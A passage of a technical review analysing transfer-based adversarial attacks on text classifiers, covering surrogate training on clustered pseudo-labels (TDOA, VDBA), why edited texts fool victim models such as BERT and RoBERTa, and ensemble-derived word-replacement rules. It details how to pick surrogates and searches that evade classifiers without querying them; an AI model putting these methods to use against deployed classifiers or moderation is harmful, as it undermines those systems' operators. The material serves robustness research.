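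The cluster assumption is equivalent to assuming that the decision boundary runs through a region with few points, since a boundary through the middle of a dense cluster would put close neighbours in different classes. Chapelle and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. An image on the boundary between 0 and 1 would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people seldom write.

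Mey and Loog call the cluster assumption very strong because it allows exponentially fast learning. Suppose 90% of the texts in a cluster are positive, and someone labels a few of them at random and gives the whole cluster the majority label. That label will be wrong 10% of the time with one text, 2.8% with three and 0.9% with five. An untargeted attack does not require cluster labels.

The manifold assumption is that high-dimensional data lie roughly on a low-dimensional manifold. A rolled-up sheet of paper is a two-dimensional example, because two numbers describe any position on it even though it sits in three-dimensional space. Embeddings with hundreds of components might likewise vary in far fewer independent ways. Many definitions add that points on the same manifold share a class.

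Distances along a manifold can differ greatly from straight-line distances. The ends of a horseshoe that covers 300 degrees of a circle with radius 1 are 1 unit apart in a straight line but 5.24 units apart along the curve. If the class changes halfway round, the ends belong to different classes even though they are close together. K-means uses only straight-line distance.

Wang and colleagues state both assumptions more loosely. Their cluster assumption is that semantically similar texts lie closer together in feature space, and their manifold assumption adds that similar instances lie close together on a low-dimensional manifold. Neither version involves classes or sparse regions. Both describe the embedding model, and they could hold even if the victim's classes were thoroughly mixed. "I loved this kettle" and "I hated this kettle" share a subject and nearly all their words, so an embedding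 model might reasonably place them side by side. The looser assumptions are a reason to expect sensible groups of texts, but they don't indicate where a sentiment classifier's boundary lies.

### From clusters to transfer

The stricter definitions support a better argument for transfer:

1. Texts form dense clusters in embedding space, with few texts between them.
2. Most texts in a cluster belong to one class.
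3. An accurate victim model gives most texts in a cluster the same label, so its boundary runs between clusters.
4. A surrogate trained on cluster labels also has its boundary between clusters.
5. An edit moves a text out of its cluster and across the surrogate's boundary.
6. The same edit changes the victim's label.

If the clustering algorithm finds the right clusters, the argument holds as far as the surrogate's boundary, but it doesn't follow that a text that crosses this boundary also crosses the victim's. Both boundaries lie somewhere in the sparse region, and the assumptions don't fix where. Chapelle and colleagues note that when a sparse region separates two points, their outputs "need not be close", so the outputs can differ but don't have to. Many searches stop as soon as the surrogate's label changes, which leaves the edited text just beyond the surrogate's boundary, where the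 assumptions don't determine the victim's label.

The attacker could keep editing until the text reached the other cluster. The victim's label would then very probably change, but under the cluster assumption the correct label would probably have changed too. For example, a complaint rewritten until it falls in the cluster of praise is most likely praise. Stopping in the gap between the clusters makes a change in meaning less likely, but the edits may then not transfer to the victim.

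VDBA's use of its own victim texts resembles transductive learning, in which an algorithm predicts labels only for a fixed set of points, but the edited versions of those texts are outside that set.

### An illustration on a line

Suppose that an embedding is a single number between 0 and 1. All negative reviews lie between 0 and 0.3, all positive ones between 0.7 and 1, and the gap is empty. Any boundary in the gap classifies every review correctly. For the sake of illustration, assume that the victim's boundary b is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap. An edit that moves a negative review to a point x in the gap fools the victim if b is below x, so

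P(transfer) = (x − 0.3) / 0.4

If the reviews are spread evenly over both clusters, K-means divides them at 0.5. An edit that stops just past that point transfers half the time. If the surrogate's boundary were at 0.4, the search would stop sooner and only 25% of the edits would transfer, compared with 75% for a boundary at 0.6. All three surrogates agree with the victim on every unedited review. This may partly explain why He and colleagues found that copies with almost the same accuracy differed so much in transfer.

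A similarity limit restricts how far a review can move. If the limit is 0.25, a review at 0.3 can reach 0.55, where it would have a 62.5% chance of fooling the victim. A review at 0.2 can reach only 0.45, so the search on the K-means surrogate fails. If the attacker submitted that version anyway, it would have a 37.5% chance of fooling the victim.

The model also shows why several versions of a text can fail together. Five versions at 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54 all fail if the victim's boundary is above 0.54, so at least one succeeds only 60% of the time. If the attempts were independent, with the same individual chances, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. TDOA's five versions against GPT-4o similarly succeeded less often than independent attempts would have.

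The uniform distribution is made up, and real training methods don't place boundaries at random. Some keep the boundary as far as possible from the training points, which would put it near 0.5 here. If the victim's boundary always fell between 0.45 and 0.55, every edit that reached 0.55 would transfer. Transfer therefore depends on how similarly the two models divide a region where they have almost no data, and their architectures and training methods can affect this as much as the clusters do.

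VDBA's failures are consistent with this. *No Query, No Access* reports that failed attacks often changed the surrogate's probability only slightly, for example from 0.52 to 0.47, so VDBA rejects edits with such small effects.

### Whether edited texts leave the manifold

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested whether attacks on real texts end up in sparse regions. They computed embeddings of ordinary texts with three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They then trained a generator to produce similar embeddings, so that its possible outputs approximated the manifold. For a text with embedding t, they measured

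d(t) = ‖t − t̂‖

where t̂ is the nearest embedding in a sample of the generator's outputs. A large d(t) means that the text lies far from the approximate manifold.

One experiment compared three versions of IMDB film reviews: the originals, versions edited by BERT-Attack, and versions in which random synonyms replaced the same average share of words. The random replacements barely changed the reviews' distance from the manifold, while the BERT-Attack versions were clearly farther away for all three language models. Replacing words therefore doesn't push a text off the manifold by itself, but choosing the replacements to change a prediction tends to.

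Another experiment suggests that the manifold consists of separate pieces, as the cluster assumption requires. Nguyen and Luu's generator, an InfoGAN, has a discrete input that selects a piece. They replaced the InfoGAN with a DCGAN, whose outputs must form one connected region and so may fill the gaps between clusters. Their defence moves each embedding to t̂ before classifying it, which should help less if the generator can produce points in the gaps. The table gives the accuracy of the defended classifiers under BERT-Attack on IMDB.

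| Language model | Separate pieces, InfoGAN (%) | One connected region, DCGAN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33.70 | 4.30 |
| RoBERTa | 51.60 | 2.90 |
| XLNet | 19.20 | 4.00 |

The connected generator also reproduced ordinary embeddings less accurately, so its poor results may have more than one cause.

RoBERTa's accuracy under BERT-Attack was 0.1% without the defence and 51.6% with it. This rise suggests that many edited texts were still closer to their original cluster than to one of the wrong class, because moving them to a nearby natural embedding restored the right label. However, t̂ comes from a random sample, and this randomness may also have made it harder for the attack to find good edits.

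These results support the idea that edited texts leave the regions that ordinary texts occupy, but Nguyen and Luu did not test transfer. Each language model supplied both the embeddings and the classifier under attack, and the attack chose edits for their effect on that classifier. An edited text may lie off the manifold in BERT's embeddings but on it in RoBERTa's. Measuring the same edited texts in both models' embeddings would show which had left both manifolds, and comparing the two classifiers' predictions would show whether those texts were more likely to fool both.

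Some adversarial examples also stay on the manifold. Nguyen and Luu cite image research that treats these as ordinary generalisation errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new but natural inputs. Whether such examples transfer depends on two models making the same mistakes, and the gap between clusters does not explain why they would.

### Negation, antonyms and topics

Texts from opposite classes are often similar. "The film is good" and "The film is not good" differ by one word, and people commonly write both. A sentiment boundary has to pass between them even if an embedding model places them in the same dense cluster. A classifier trained on sentiment labels can learn to separate such pairs, but K-means groups texts by their existing distances, without using labels.

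Antonyms cause a similar problem. Many embedding models learn a word's vector from the words around it, so "good" and "bad" can have close vectors because both can complete a sentence such as "The acting was...". TextFooler takes its replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, which pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A general embedding model used for clustering may lack that adjustment. If the same model also computes the similarity score, a replacement that reverses a review's meaning may pass the similarity check.

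Clusters may also follow topic instead of sentiment. Suppose that the first coordinate of an embedding represents topic and the second represents sentiment:

| Group of reviews | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Praise for films | (3, 1) |
| Complaints about films | (3, −1) |
| Praise for appliances | (−3, 1) |
| Complaints about appliances | (−3, −1) |

With two clusters and one review per group, dividing by topic leaves each review 1 unit from its centre, for a total squared distance of 4. Dividing by sentiment leaves each review 3 units from its centre, for a total of 36. K-means therefore separates film reviews from appliance reviews. An attack using a surrogate trained on these labels would favour edits that make a film review resemble an appliance review, and those edits might not change the output of a victim that classifies sentiment.

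The cluster assumption holds in this example because each of the four groups contains only one class. The mistake is to look for two clusters instead of four. With four, the cluster nearest to praise for films would be complaints about films, and an edit toward it would change the evidence for sentiment. An attacker without labels has no direct way to discover the mistake.

An experiment in *No Query, No Access* shows how much the victim's own classes matter. It used VDBA, whose clusters and edits don't depend on which classifier it attacks, to attack four RoBERTa classifiers with sentences from SST5.

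| Victim's training data | What the victim classifies | Number of classes | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC6 | Type of question | 6 | 19.37 |
| Financial PhraseBank | Sentiment of financial news | 3 | 33.76 |
| SST5 | Sentiment of film reviews | 5 | 45.03 |
| GoEmotions | Emotions in comments | 28 | 85.68 |

A sentence from a film review has no correct question type, so an attack on the TREC6 classifier can succeed only by changing the prediction. Nearly one edit in five changed it, although there is little reason to expect clusters of film-review sentences to match question types. Some of the 45.03% on SST5 may therefore come from edits that would change the prediction of almost any text classifier. However, the TREC6 figure isn't a precise baseline, because a classifier may be unusually stable or unstable on texts so unlike its training data.

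Clusters that match classes also explain little of the GoEmotions result, since two clusters cannot match 28 emotions. *No Query, No Access* attributes the high rate to the shorter average distance between classes when there are more of them.

### Replacing the embeddings and the clustering algorithm

If the attacks work because clusters capture meaning, they should be much less successful with poorer embeddings. Both papers report how much the embeddings and the clustering algorithm matter, using ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a method.

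The most informative replacement was one-hot encoding, which uses no pretrained model. In its simplest form, it represents a text as a vector with one component for each word in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise. "A dreadful film", "A terrible film" and "A superb film" are then all a squared distance of 2 apart. The vectors don't capture that "dreadful" is closer in meaning to "terrible" than to "superb", so even the looser assumption about similar texts holds only to the extent that similar texts use the same words.

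In VDBA, replacing the pretrained models T5 and CLIP with one-hot vectors lowered the attack success rate by only about 1.5% and hardly changed similarity. T5 was trained on text and CLIP on images paired with text, yet they gave comparable results. In TDOA, T5, CLIP, XLNet and one-hot vectors all had success rates between 40% and 50%, and none was consistently best.

The choice of clustering algorithm also made little difference. Both papers compared K-means with spectral clustering and with BIRCH, which summarises the data in a tree of small groups before clustering them. Spectral clustering is relevant to the manifold assumption because it links nearby points and can follow a curved shape such as the horseshoe. If the embeddings lay on curved manifolds and this mattered to the attack, spectral clustering should have outperformed K-means, but it did not do so consistently in either paper.

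In TDOA's tests on the Emotion dataset, ASR ranged from 50.30% to 51.90% across the three algorithms, but LI-ASR, the measure for victims that return several labels, ranged from 41.36% to 53.65%. The wider range probably comes more from differences among the victims than among the algorithms, because LI-ASR varied almost as much across the three multi-label victims with K-means alone.

These results are evidence against the idea that the attacks need clusters of texts with similar meanings. They don't rule it out, because one-hot clusters could still partly reflect sentiment through words such as "bad" and "boring". TDOA's test is weaker evidence than VDBA's because TDOA adds the victim model's outputs to the vectors before clustering.

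A direct control would be to shuffle the pseudo-labels at random among the texts and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. If VDBA still succeeded about 40% of the time, the clusters would contribute almost nothing, and most of the success would come from the search for edits. Neither paper reports such a test. VDBA's ablations do suggest that the search and the number of surrogates matter more than the embeddings. Increasing the rounds of surrogate training from one to four raised the ASR by at least 25% but considerably reduced similarity.

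The clusters may still help by giving the surrogate a few broad classes, whatever those classes contain. That would explain why changing the number of clusters affected TDOA more than changing the embeddings did. It would also fit the coarse-label hypothesis, but it would not show that the coarse labels have to represent meaning.

### Other explanations of transfer

Research on images offers explanations of adversarial examples that don't depend on clusters. Early accounts placed these examples in improbable regions of the data manifold. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts this with the view that they fill continuous regions along particular directions. On the second view, an attacker doesn't need to find a small region, and the same directions should work on several models if those models learn similar functions.

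In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues looked for many perpendicular directions in which a small change fools a model. They found that adversarial examples that transfer between two networks trained on handwritten digits span a space of about 25 dimensions. The more such directions two models have, the more likely they are to share some.

They also compared the models' boundaries and found that, in any direction from a data point, the distance to a model's boundary was on average larger than the distance between the two models' boundaries. On the line in the earlier illustration, a review at 0.2 might be 0.3 from the surrogate's boundary at 0.5, with the victim's boundary only 0.05 farther on. An attacker who moved the review slightly more than 0.05 past the surrogate's boundary would then fool both models. The cluster assumption does not imply that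 two models' boundaries are close together relative to their distance from the data, but these measurements show that they were for digit images.

Adversarial examples don't always transfer between two models, even when both make few errors on the same task and are easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a modified set of digits on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models.

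Another account concerns gradients. Demontis and colleagues, in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), relate transfer to how well the surrogate's gradient lines up with the victim's. For a small change of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss changes by approximately

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

Here g is the gradient of the victim's loss, and θ is the angle between g and the surrogate's gradient. If ε is 0.1 and ‖g‖ is 5, an attacker who knew g could raise the loss by about 0.5. An attacker using the surrogate's gradient instead would raise it by about 0.4 if cos θ is 0.8, but only 0.05 if cos θ is 0.1. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a high cosine means the models have learned something in common.

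The formula is an approximation that holds only for small steps. Gu and colleagues describe a measure by Liang and colleagues that avoids this limitation by comparing two complete attacks on the victim, one made using the surrogate and the other using the victim itself. The measure divides the effect of the first by the effect of the second. A value near 1 means that the surrogate was almost as useful as access to the victim.

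Neither method carries over directly to text, because two language models may split words differently and have unrelated embedding spaces. A comparable test could make the same word replacements in the input to both models and compare the changes in their probabilities. If replacing "awful" with "dire" raises the surrogate's probability for "positive" by 0.24 but the victim's by only 0.02, the surrogate poorly predicts how that replacement affects the victim, however well the two models agree on ordinary reviews.

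A gradient comparison measures how similar two models are but doesn't explain why. Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), attribute the similarity to patterns in the data that really do predict the class but are easy to alter. Two classifiers trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so altering them fools both. The 2019 review describes a related argument, that classifiers relying on the same weak features are vulnerable to the same changes.

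In text, such a pattern might be a common word that carries more weight than its rarer synonyms. If film reviewers write "awful" much more often than "dire", many classifiers will learn that "awful" is a strong sign of a negative review and learn less about "dire". Replacing "awful" with "dire" then removes evidence from all of them, although a reader sees little difference. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) describes a detector based on the assumption that attacks favour words that seldom appear in the victim's training set.

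Rare words could also account for the puzzling results with one-hot vectors. An attack that replaces common words with uncommon ones might fool many classifiers even if its surrogate learned meaningless groups, because the replacements themselves weaken the evidence the classifiers rely on. He et al. found that misspellings transferred better than synonyms, which fits this explanation because misspelt words are rarer than synonyms. Comparing VDBA's edits with random replacements that use equally rare words would show how much the surrogate adds.

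## Finding edits that carry over to the victim model

Most attacks search the surrogate with the same method that produced "A plodding film with a dire script". They rank words by the effect of deleting them, replace the highest-ranked ones with synonyms and stop when the surrogate's label changes. This finds edits that fool the surrogate, but no step makes those edits more likely to transfer to the victim.

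### Where the word ranking goes wrong

Deleting a word measures its importance but doesn't show whether replacing it with a synonym will help the attack. PWWS, a word-replacement attack from 2019, therefore multiplies each word's importance by the change in probability that its replacement causes. This lowers the ranking of important words that have no useful synonym.

An attack that replaces words in order of importance still leaves many combinations of words untried. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2024) gives the example "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers", which a sentiment classifier labels negative. The words "movie", "not" and "hate" have the highest importance scores, at 14.1, 13.1 and 11.1. PWWS replaces all three to get "I do really like this photo because I dislike thrillers", which the classifier still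 labels negative. Changing only "because" to "as" in the original sentence switches the label to positive, although "because" scores −0.1 and ranks eighth of the ten words.

Ni and colleagues find such edits by random sampling. Their attack varies how many words to replace, which ones and with what, and then tries to restore original words without losing the new label. This suits an attacker who can query the victim model, but on a surrogate it might make transfer worse. "Because" and "as" mean the same thing here, so another classifier is unlikely to treat them differently. Restoring words can also bring the text back towards the surrogate's decision boundary.

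### Why the first label change is a poor place to stop

The surrogate gave the edited film review a 0.58 probability of being positive. The victim's probability will differ at least slightly, and a small difference is enough to keep it below 0.5.

The difference also tends to hurt the attacker, because the search picks whichever synonym scores best on the surrogate. Suppose "tedious" has ten synonyms that would all affect the victim equally. The surrogate's scores for them still vary because of chance in training, and the highest is probably an overestimate. If the surrogate's errors in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest of the ten scores is too high by 0.2 × 1.54 = 0.31 on average.

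After two replacements, the surrogate overstates the attacker's progress by 0.62 in log-odds. The surrogate's probability of 0.58 has log-odds of 0.32, so if the models otherwise agree, the victim's log-odds are about −0.30. This corresponds to a probability of 0.43, so the victim still classifies the text as negative. If a third replacement raised the surrogate's probability to 0.75, the same calculation would give 0.54 for the victim. The attacker would gain a margin, but the text would be less similar to the original.

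*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem as overfitting to weaknesses specific to the attacker's own models.

Edits that transfer may change the victim's label by only a narrow margin. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) gives three versions of a text about possible bankruptcy, which end in "hapless stability", "short stability" and "inadequate stability". BERT labelled all three positive, with probabilities from 74.8% to 89.7%. ELECTRA, another pretrained model, also labelled them positive, but with probabilities of only 50.3% to 52.7%. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, kept the original label. The paper presents these sentences as evidence of transfer between architectures, but it selected sentences that fooled at least two of four models, so some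 transfer was certain.

### Searching towards the farthest label

TDOA directs its search toward the coarse label least similar to the victim text, so that a text near the surrogate's boundary doesn't just cross into the neighbouring group.

The attacker first represents each coarse label Cⱼ by the average embedding of its auxiliary texts:

E(Cⱼ) = (1/nⱼ) Σ E(x), summed over the nⱼ texts x with label Cⱼ

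The victim's answers helped to form the groups, but this average uses only the texts. The attacker then measures the distance from the victim text x to each label and picks the largest:

dⱼ = 1 − cos(E(x), E(Cⱼ))

y_far = the label Cⱼ with the largest dⱼ

If the victim text has the embedding (3, 4) and the three labels have averages of (4, 3), (5, 0) and (4, −3), the distances are 0.04, 0.40 and 1. The search therefore targets the third label. It ranks words with the same deletion test as in the film-review example, but measures how much probability each deletion adds to that label.

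Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Mike hate this awful food." The surrogate gives the farthest label a probability of 0.06, and deleting "hate" or "awful" raises that probability the most. The attack first replaces "hate" with "abhor," the synonym that most increases that probability, and then replaces "awful" in the same way.

Let xₜ be the text after t replacements and s the label that the surrogate predicts. The search ends at

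t* = the smallest t for which s(xₜ) ≠ s(x) or similarity(xₜ, x) ≤ 0.94

By this definition, the attack returns the text at t* no matter which condition ended the search. It can therefore submit texts that never fooled the surrogate, some of which may fall slightly below the similarity limit.

The rule also accepts a change to any other label. Suppose the surrogate gives a text's original label a probability of 0.55, a neighbouring label 0.39 and the farthest label 0.06. A search that moves probability from the original label to the neighbouring one stops when the original label falls just below 0.47. If a search for the farthest label takes probability only from the original label, it continues until the original label falls below 0.39. The neighbouring label then has the highest probability, so the search stops with the farthest label at only about 0.22. This search moves the text further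 from its original label than the first one does, but doesn't reach the target label.

Wang and colleagues compared TDOA with and without this strategy. With it, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 37.05% to 45.53%, and LI-ASR, the measure for victims that return several labels, rose from 33.81% to 40.71%. They first write that the strategy increases both rates, but then describe a decrease in ASR from 45.53% to 37.05% and a "rise" in LI-ASR from 40.71% to 33.81%. The main results resolve the inconsistency, because they list an average LI-ASR of 40.71% for the complete attack.

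The size of the gain in ASR is less certain. In the main results, 45.53% is the average for the Emotion dataset alone, while the average over both datasets is about 43.5%. If 37.05% is an average over both datasets, the strategy added 6.4 percentage points instead of 8.5. Some of the gain may come from larger edits, since average similarity fell from 0.978 to 0.969.

### VDBA's hierarchy of surrogates

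VDBA deals with texts near the boundary by training more surrogates. The first surrogate learns to separate two clusters of victim texts. The attacker then splits each cluster in two, trains another surrogate on each split, and can repeat this on the smaller clusters. A neutral sentence such as "The film runs for two hours" might lie on the boundary between praise and complaints but well inside one of the smaller clusters.

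The deeper surrogates have less training data. SST5 provides 2,210 victim texts, so even splits would leave about 1,105 for each surrogate on the second level and 550 on the third. The attack also runs every surrogate on every text, so a surrogate trained only to divide positive texts into two groups may edit a negative one.

*No Query, No Access* reports training eight surrogates, but three levels should produce 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The paper's formula, 2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2ᵘ for u rounds, gives 15 for three rounds. The paper doesn't explain why these numbers differ.

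VDBA runs five existing attacks on each surrogate, so a text has 35 candidate edits with seven surrogates or 40 with eight. It scores each candidate x′ by

score = 3 · (P(y | x) − P(y | x′)) + cos(E(x), E(x′))

where y is the surrogate's original label for the text. A candidate must lower that label's probability by at least 0.35 and have a similarity of at least 0.85. VDBA submits the candidate with the highest score. The table applies these rules to four invented candidates.

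| Candidate | Probability before | Probability after | Drop | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.98 | Rejected, drop too small |
| B | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Rejected, similarity too low |
| C | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Score 2.25, submitted |
| D | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.97 | Score 2.11 |

Candidate C wins although D is much closer to the original. Accepted candidates all have similarities between 0.85 and 1, so a probability drop that is larger by more than 0.05 outweighs any difference in similarity.

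The minimum drop of 0.35 removes candidates that start near a surrogate's boundary, such as A, but not those that end near it. C and D both end just below 0.5, where a small disagreement between the models can prevent transfer. Capping the final probability, at 0.30 for example, would address that problem. The score also compares probabilities from different surrogates, so it may favour an overconfident one.

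More levels raised the ASR in every test:

| Levels | SST5, RoBERTa (%) | SST5, DistilBERT (%) | SST5 similarity | Emotion, RoBERTa (%) | Emotion, DistilBERT (%) | Emotion similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.29 | 40.90 | 0.962 | 30.65 | 28.55 | 0.978 |
| 2 | 37.68 | 45.42 | 0.954 | 35.20 | 33.95 | 0.966 |
| 3 | 45.03 | 52.08 | 0.950 | 42.05 | 43.15 | 0.949 |
| 4 | 58.42 | 64.49 | 0.916 | 57.85 | 61.60 | 0.913 |

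The fourth level added the most, 12 to 18 percentage points, but it also reduced similarity the most, so the main experiments use three levels.

The number of search methods mattered about as much. Going from one method to five raised the ASR by about 21 points on SST5 and by 10 to 12 on Emotion, and similarity rose too. Having more candidates therefore doesn't lower similarity by itself, which suggests that the deeper surrogates lead to larger edits. *No Query, No Access* calls the improvement from five methods to seven negligible, but on SST5 it was 5.4 points against RoBERTa and 4.4 against DistilBERT.

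### What the theorem about more surrogates proves

*No Query, No Access* also gives a theorem in support of the hierarchy. Let p₁, …, pₘ be the probabilities that edits from each of m surrogates fool the victim, and let F(p) be the chance that any one of these values is at most p. The proof assumes that the values are independent, so that

P(max(p₁, …, pₘ) > p) = 1 − F(p)ᵐ

This approaches 1 as m grows, provided F(p) is below 1. For example, if one surrogate has a 20% chance of exceeding a success probability of 0.6, the best of seven has a 79% chance.

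VDBA's surrogates are unlikely to be independent because they share an architecture and train on overlapping sets of texts. If all seven had the same success probability, the chance would stay at 20%.

Even with independence, the theorem shows only that the best draw tends to improve as the number of draws grows. An attacker who makes no queries can't tell which draw is best. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of seven surrogates averages 0.875, but an attacker who picks one at random succeeds half the time, however many there are. An attacker allowed several submissions could try them all, but VDBA submits one, so additional surrogates help only to the extent that its score predicts transfer. The rising success rates in the table support the hierarchy better than the theorem does, although the larger edits may account for part of the rise.

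A companion theorem about search methods is more useful to such an attacker. It concerns the chance that at least one candidate meets the similarity limit, and the attacker can check whether a candidate does so without the victim model. If each of five methods independently meets the limit half the time, at least one does so about 97% of the time. The proof wrongly claims that this chance must approach 1 if infinitely many methods have some chance of success. For example, if the methods' chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the limit is about 0.71. This error hardly matters for an attack that uses five methods.

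### Which differences between models reduce transfer

Yuan and colleagues studied the choice of surrogate more systematically, using 63 classifiers that included convolutional networks, recurrent networks (LSTMs) and BERT-family models. The classifiers sorted AG News articles by topic or MR film reviews by sentiment. For each pair of models, they attacked 1,000 test texts on one, chose 500 successful edits at random and measured the share that also fooled the other. This share, called the fooling rate, excludes attacks that failed on the first model.

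Some victims are easier to fool than others, so each had its own baseline, which was the transfer rate between two copies of the same model that started training from different random parameters. The table gives the average gap from that baseline, in percentage points, when the surrogate differed from the victim in one property. The genetic attack keeps a population of edited texts and repeatedly combines the best ones.

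| Property that differs | AG News, PWWS | MR, PWWS | AG News, genetic attack | MR, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word embeddings | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation, the way a model splits text into words, parts of words or single characters, mattered most in all four columns. A word-level model may have learned little about a rare synonym, while a character-level model can recognise part of its spelling. With the genetic attack, however, no mismatch made a difference of more than five points, so the effect of a mismatch depends heavily on the search method.

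The next table gives transfer rates, in per cent, on AG News under PWWS. GloVe is a set of pretrained word vectors, and ELMo is a pretrained model that uses both words and characters.

| Surrogate's input | GloVe victim | Character victim | ELMo victim | BERT-family victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, random initial vectors | 38.9 | 21.4 | 31.5 | 16.6 |
| Words, GloVe | 50.3 | 21.9 | 33.6 | 17.4 |
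| Characters | 23.3 | 38.6 | 30.0 | 18.6 |
| Words and characters, ELMo | 37.9 | 25.6 | 67.9 | 21.6 |
| Parts of words, BERT family | 32.9 | 32.8 | 40.8 | 39.6 |

Edits made on GloVe models fooled BERT-family victims 17.4% of the time, compared with 32.9% in the other direction. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT models spread their attention over more words, which may explain why changing a few keywords seldom fools them.

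The BERT family looks like the safest choice of surrogate for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's design. Edits found with BERT-family surrogates transferred to every type of victim at least 32.8% of the time, while the lowest rate for each of the other surrogate types in the table was between 16.6% and 21.6%. Yuan and colleagues say that BERT's edits transfer slightly worse than others, but these averages don't support that as a general rule.

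For each task, all the models were trained on the same standard training set, so the rates show only the effect of model design. An attacker with different auxiliary data should expect lower rates.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker can also search for edits that fool several models together. Yuan and colleagues average the models' raw class scores and use the result as a single surrogate, called an ensemble. Averaging reduces the overestimates described earlier. If six models had independent errors of the same size, the average excess per replacement would fall from 0.31 to 0.13.

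They chose the members with a genetic algorithm. It starts from random sets of models, merges pairs of good sets, draws a new set from each merger and sometimes replaces one member. It rates a set S by

f(S) = average over targets t of max over s in S of min over attacks a of r(s, t, a)

Here r(s, t, a) is the share of edits made on model s with attack a that fool target t, where s and t must be different models. For each target, the formula scores each member by the lower of its two attacks' rates and selects the member with the highest score.

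As a rough example, we can treat each type in the table above as a single model and use only the PWWS rates for the four victims shown. ELMo and BERT together cover the victims at 37.9%, 32.8%, 40.8% and 21.6%, an average of 33.3%. GloVe and the character model average only 24.4%. The formula only approximates an ensemble's performance, because it rates the members separately while the attack combines them.

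Ensembles transferred better than single models. The algorithm usually chose better ensembles than a senior researcher who picked models by hand, especially when the ensembles were small. Transfer sometimes exceeded the baseline for two copies of the same model. The gains shrank beyond six members.

Yuan and colleagues then used a six-model ensemble to derive general replacement rules, such as "replace 'excellent' with 'splendid' in a negative review". They tried each replacement throughout the training set and averaged its effect on the ensemble's scores. To attack a text, they applied the strongest rules to up to 30% of its words, without stopping when the label first changed. A rule's average effect over many texts is less likely to reflect a quirk of one sentence.

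For comparison, they also derived rules without a surrogate, based on how strongly each word is associated with each class in the training data. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) of both kinds of rules, which don't query the victim, with that of two attacks that do.

| Victims | Dataset | Rules from word counts (%) | Rules from ensemble (%) | PWWS on victim (%) | Genetic attack on victim (%) |
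|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models | AG News | 39.6 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 82.4 |
| All 63 models | MR | 79.0 | 87.7 | 92.0 | 95.8 |
| BERT | AG News | 19.7 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 65.5 |
| BERT | MR | 45.1 | 58.3 | 78.5 | 92.8 |

On AG News, the ensemble's rules matched PWWS, which used about 176 queries per text. Word counts alone reached 79% on MR, which supports the idea that many classifiers rely on the same common words that signal a class. The ensemble still added 9 to 29 points. However, these attackers had the victims' labelled training data, which most outsiders would not have.

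The rules also transferred to models that weren't used to select them. On SNLI, where a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, rules from a new ensemble fooled three such models 68% to 74% of the time. TextFooler succeeded about as often, using roughly 24 queries per text.

Some of the replacements change the meaning. One edit that fooled all 63 models turned "Nortel Networks Corp." into "Nortel Web Corp.", and another rule replaces "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews. Liu and colleagues argue that the rules have a low success rate because they ignore differences in meaning between texts. For example, "mediocre" might work in "an average film" but not in "the average running time".

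Liu and colleagues also discuss Ensemble, an attack that runs TextFooler on several models together and replaces whole words with synonyms to avoid conflicts between the models' tokenisers. They object that TextFooler makes only one pass over each text, so the attack can't improve its earlier edits. They describe all earlier transfer attacks on text as ensemble-based, but *Q-FAKER* is an exception because it steers GPT-2 with a single surrogate.

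## What happens when the auxiliary data are few, mislabelled or off-domain

Yuan and colleagues trained their surrogates on the same full, labelled training set as the victim models. An outside attacker may have only five texts, labels from a clustering algorithm, or reviews of a different kind of product. A surrogate trained on such data can be good enough by one of the usual measures but not by another.

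### Four measures of a surrogate

Task accuracy is the share of texts that the surrogate labels as people do. Agreement is the share of texts on which the surrogate and the victim model predict the same class. Label match is the extent to which the two models use the same classes. Transfer is the only measure that ultimately matters to an attacker, but the attacker can't measure it without submitting edited texts to the victim.

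A surrogate can do well on one measure, such as accuracy, and badly on another, such as agreement with the victim. If a surrogate and a victim each misclassify 100 of 1,000 reviews as positive or negative, they agree on every review when their errors fall on the same 100, but on only 800 when their errors fall on different ones. Even if they agree on every unedited review, an edit that fools the surrogate may not fool the victim. VDBA's surrogates have only two classes, so they can't accurately predict the five grades of SST5, yet the attack changed about half of one victim's predictions.

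Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, attack recurrent networks that detect fake news and start from GloVe word vectors. The attacker sends the victim network single words and turns its probabilities into scores. If a word gets 0.8 for "fake" and 0.2 for "real", it scores 0.6 for "fake" and 0 for "real". A text's score for a class is the sum of its words' scores for that class.

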